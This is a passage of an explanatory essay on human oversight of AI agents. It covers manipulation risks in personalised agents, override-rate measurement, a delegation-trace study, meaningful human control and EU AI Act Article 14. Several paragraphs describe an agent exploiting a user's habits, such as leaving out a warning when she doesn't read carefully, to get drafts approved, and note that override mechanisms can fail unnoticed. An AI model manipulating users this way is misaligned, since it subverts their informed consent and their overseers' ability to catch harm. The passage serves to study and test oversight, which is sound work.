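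An agent that remembers its user's past decisions can ask her fewer unnecessary questions. If she always approves room bookings, it can stop asking about them and save her attention for questions about journalists. Piumsomboon argues that support should change with a person's skills and goals, because fixed help eventually becomes either intrusive or inadequate. An agent that stored nothing about her would have to ask the same questions every week, and the problem of fatigue would return.

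The more an AI knows about a person, the better it can predict which actions she will allow. Piumsomboon draws on the philosophical literature to describe three forms of manipulation: bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking her into a false belief, and applying pressure that is hard to resist. *Self++* tries to prevent them by making the AI's intentions and uncertainty visible, strengthening the person's own ability to decide, and letting her refuse or reverse what the AI does. These are design principles, and an AI with a persuasive style could still influence someone who can see its intentions and uncertainty.

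Gu suggests keeping little data by default and letting users have it deleted. That reduces what the agent can exploit, but a single fact such as "doesn't read after six" may be enough to exploit, so limits on how the agent uses data also matter. A designer could let the agent use a user's habits to decide when to ask, but not what to propose or which evidence to include.

A simple test would be to change the entry to "reads carefully at all hours" and run the same task again. The time of the request may change, and perhaps its length. If the agent now includes a warning that it left out before, it was using her inattention to get the draft approved.

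### Measuring whether override works

Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 actions and the user stops 20 harmful ones from each, an override rate of 2%. If the first agent attempted 25 harmful actions and the second attempted 200, the user caught 80% of the first agent's but only 10% of the second's. A rate of zero could mean that the agent made no mistakes, that the user had stopped checking, or that stopping the agent took too much effort.

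*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) proposes recording more of what happens when a person delegates to AI, using a delegation trace with three parts. Scope is how much of the task the person hands over and how central that part is. Oversight is what the person does to check the work, such as opening the evidence or editing the answer. Recovery is whether the person notices a problem and takes back control, and with what result.

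The three parts make sense only together. One user might hand over a week of scheduling, look through it on Wednesday and restore the students' missing meetings. She has delegated far more than a user who hands over a single reply and sends it unread, but she has also overseen the agent better.

The proposal came from an online study with 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students. Each answered seven questions about what happened in short videos and then saw an answer presented as an AI's. They rated their trust in the system and said what they would do with a similar task in future.

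| Choice for a similar task | Share of 392 trials |
|---|---|
| Use the AI and check its output | 58.7% |
| Reject its help | 29.1% |
| Delegate fully | 12.2% |

Trust strongly predicted which form of delegation participants chose. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing a stronger form were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). But in 79% of high-trust trials, participants chose to check the output or do without the AI. Someone who measured only trust would have overestimated how much participants were ready to delegate.

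Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust showed no such trend. The odds rose by about 22% with each task. This could reflect fatigue, familiarity or learning, and the study can't separate them.

Half the participants also saw the answer as an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions in the video, and 16 of those 28 edited it. Participants who saw the diagram were more willing to delegate, but their delegation didn't match their trust more closely. The groups were small and uneven, so this is weak evidence about diagrams in general, but it suggests that designers shouldn't judge an explanation successful just because people delegate more after seeing it.

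All these choices were hypothetical; participants never handed over any part of a real task. Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built or tested a system that records delegation traces. Such a system's log could show that a user had a draft open for 40 seconds, but not that she read it. Recording her checking more closely would also collect more information about her habits that an agent could misuse.

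Asking users what went wrong isn't reliable either. At the start of the survey in *Babysitting AI Agents*, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific delegation failure. Of the people who later judged the scenario about excessive flattery or apology, 81% had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

The designer has to know how many harmful actions there were to find out what share of them a person stops. The designer can mix in some deliberately bad drafts that the system will never send, then count how many the person catches and how quickly. A few good drafts that look suspicious would show whether she also stops work that is fine. These tests take up the reviewer's attention, and planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so designers should treat the results as estimates. They should also test the stop button by pressing it halfway through a task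 and checking what the agent does next.

### Meaningful human control and Article 14

How much control a person should have depends on more than a catch rate. In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, which Baum and colleagues apply to agents. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would be different if those reasons were different. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and to be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

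Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, but an override button alone isn't enough to satisfy either one. A self-driving car might brake for every pedestrian and still fail to account for its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. It would then track her immediate reasons but not her broader ones. Baum and colleagues intend the normative agenda to make those broader reasons available to an agent.

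Baum and colleagues also argue that the person who sets the agenda has to answer for harm within her role, even if she did everything right. Answering means explaining and justifying what she did, not accepting blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm they couldn't have foreseen. Baum and colleagues reply that she could have taken precautions earlier against that type of harm. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider has to answer too, but this doesn't reduce her own duty to answer. A company that supplies a faulty agent therefore can't pass on its responsibility by making her click "approve".

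The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which a personal email assistant may not be. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
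- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. The article requires oversight to be effective, so a stop button alone shouldn't be enough. In the illustrative example, the user who sees all 200 requests can stop any of them, but she lets through 2.8 of the 4 harmful actions each day.

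These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

Regardless of those dates, Baum and colleagues hold that a person must be able to express her reasons to the agent, check its conduct against them and revise them in time to matter. In their view, the evidence suggests that current agents don't meet these requirements, and organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do.
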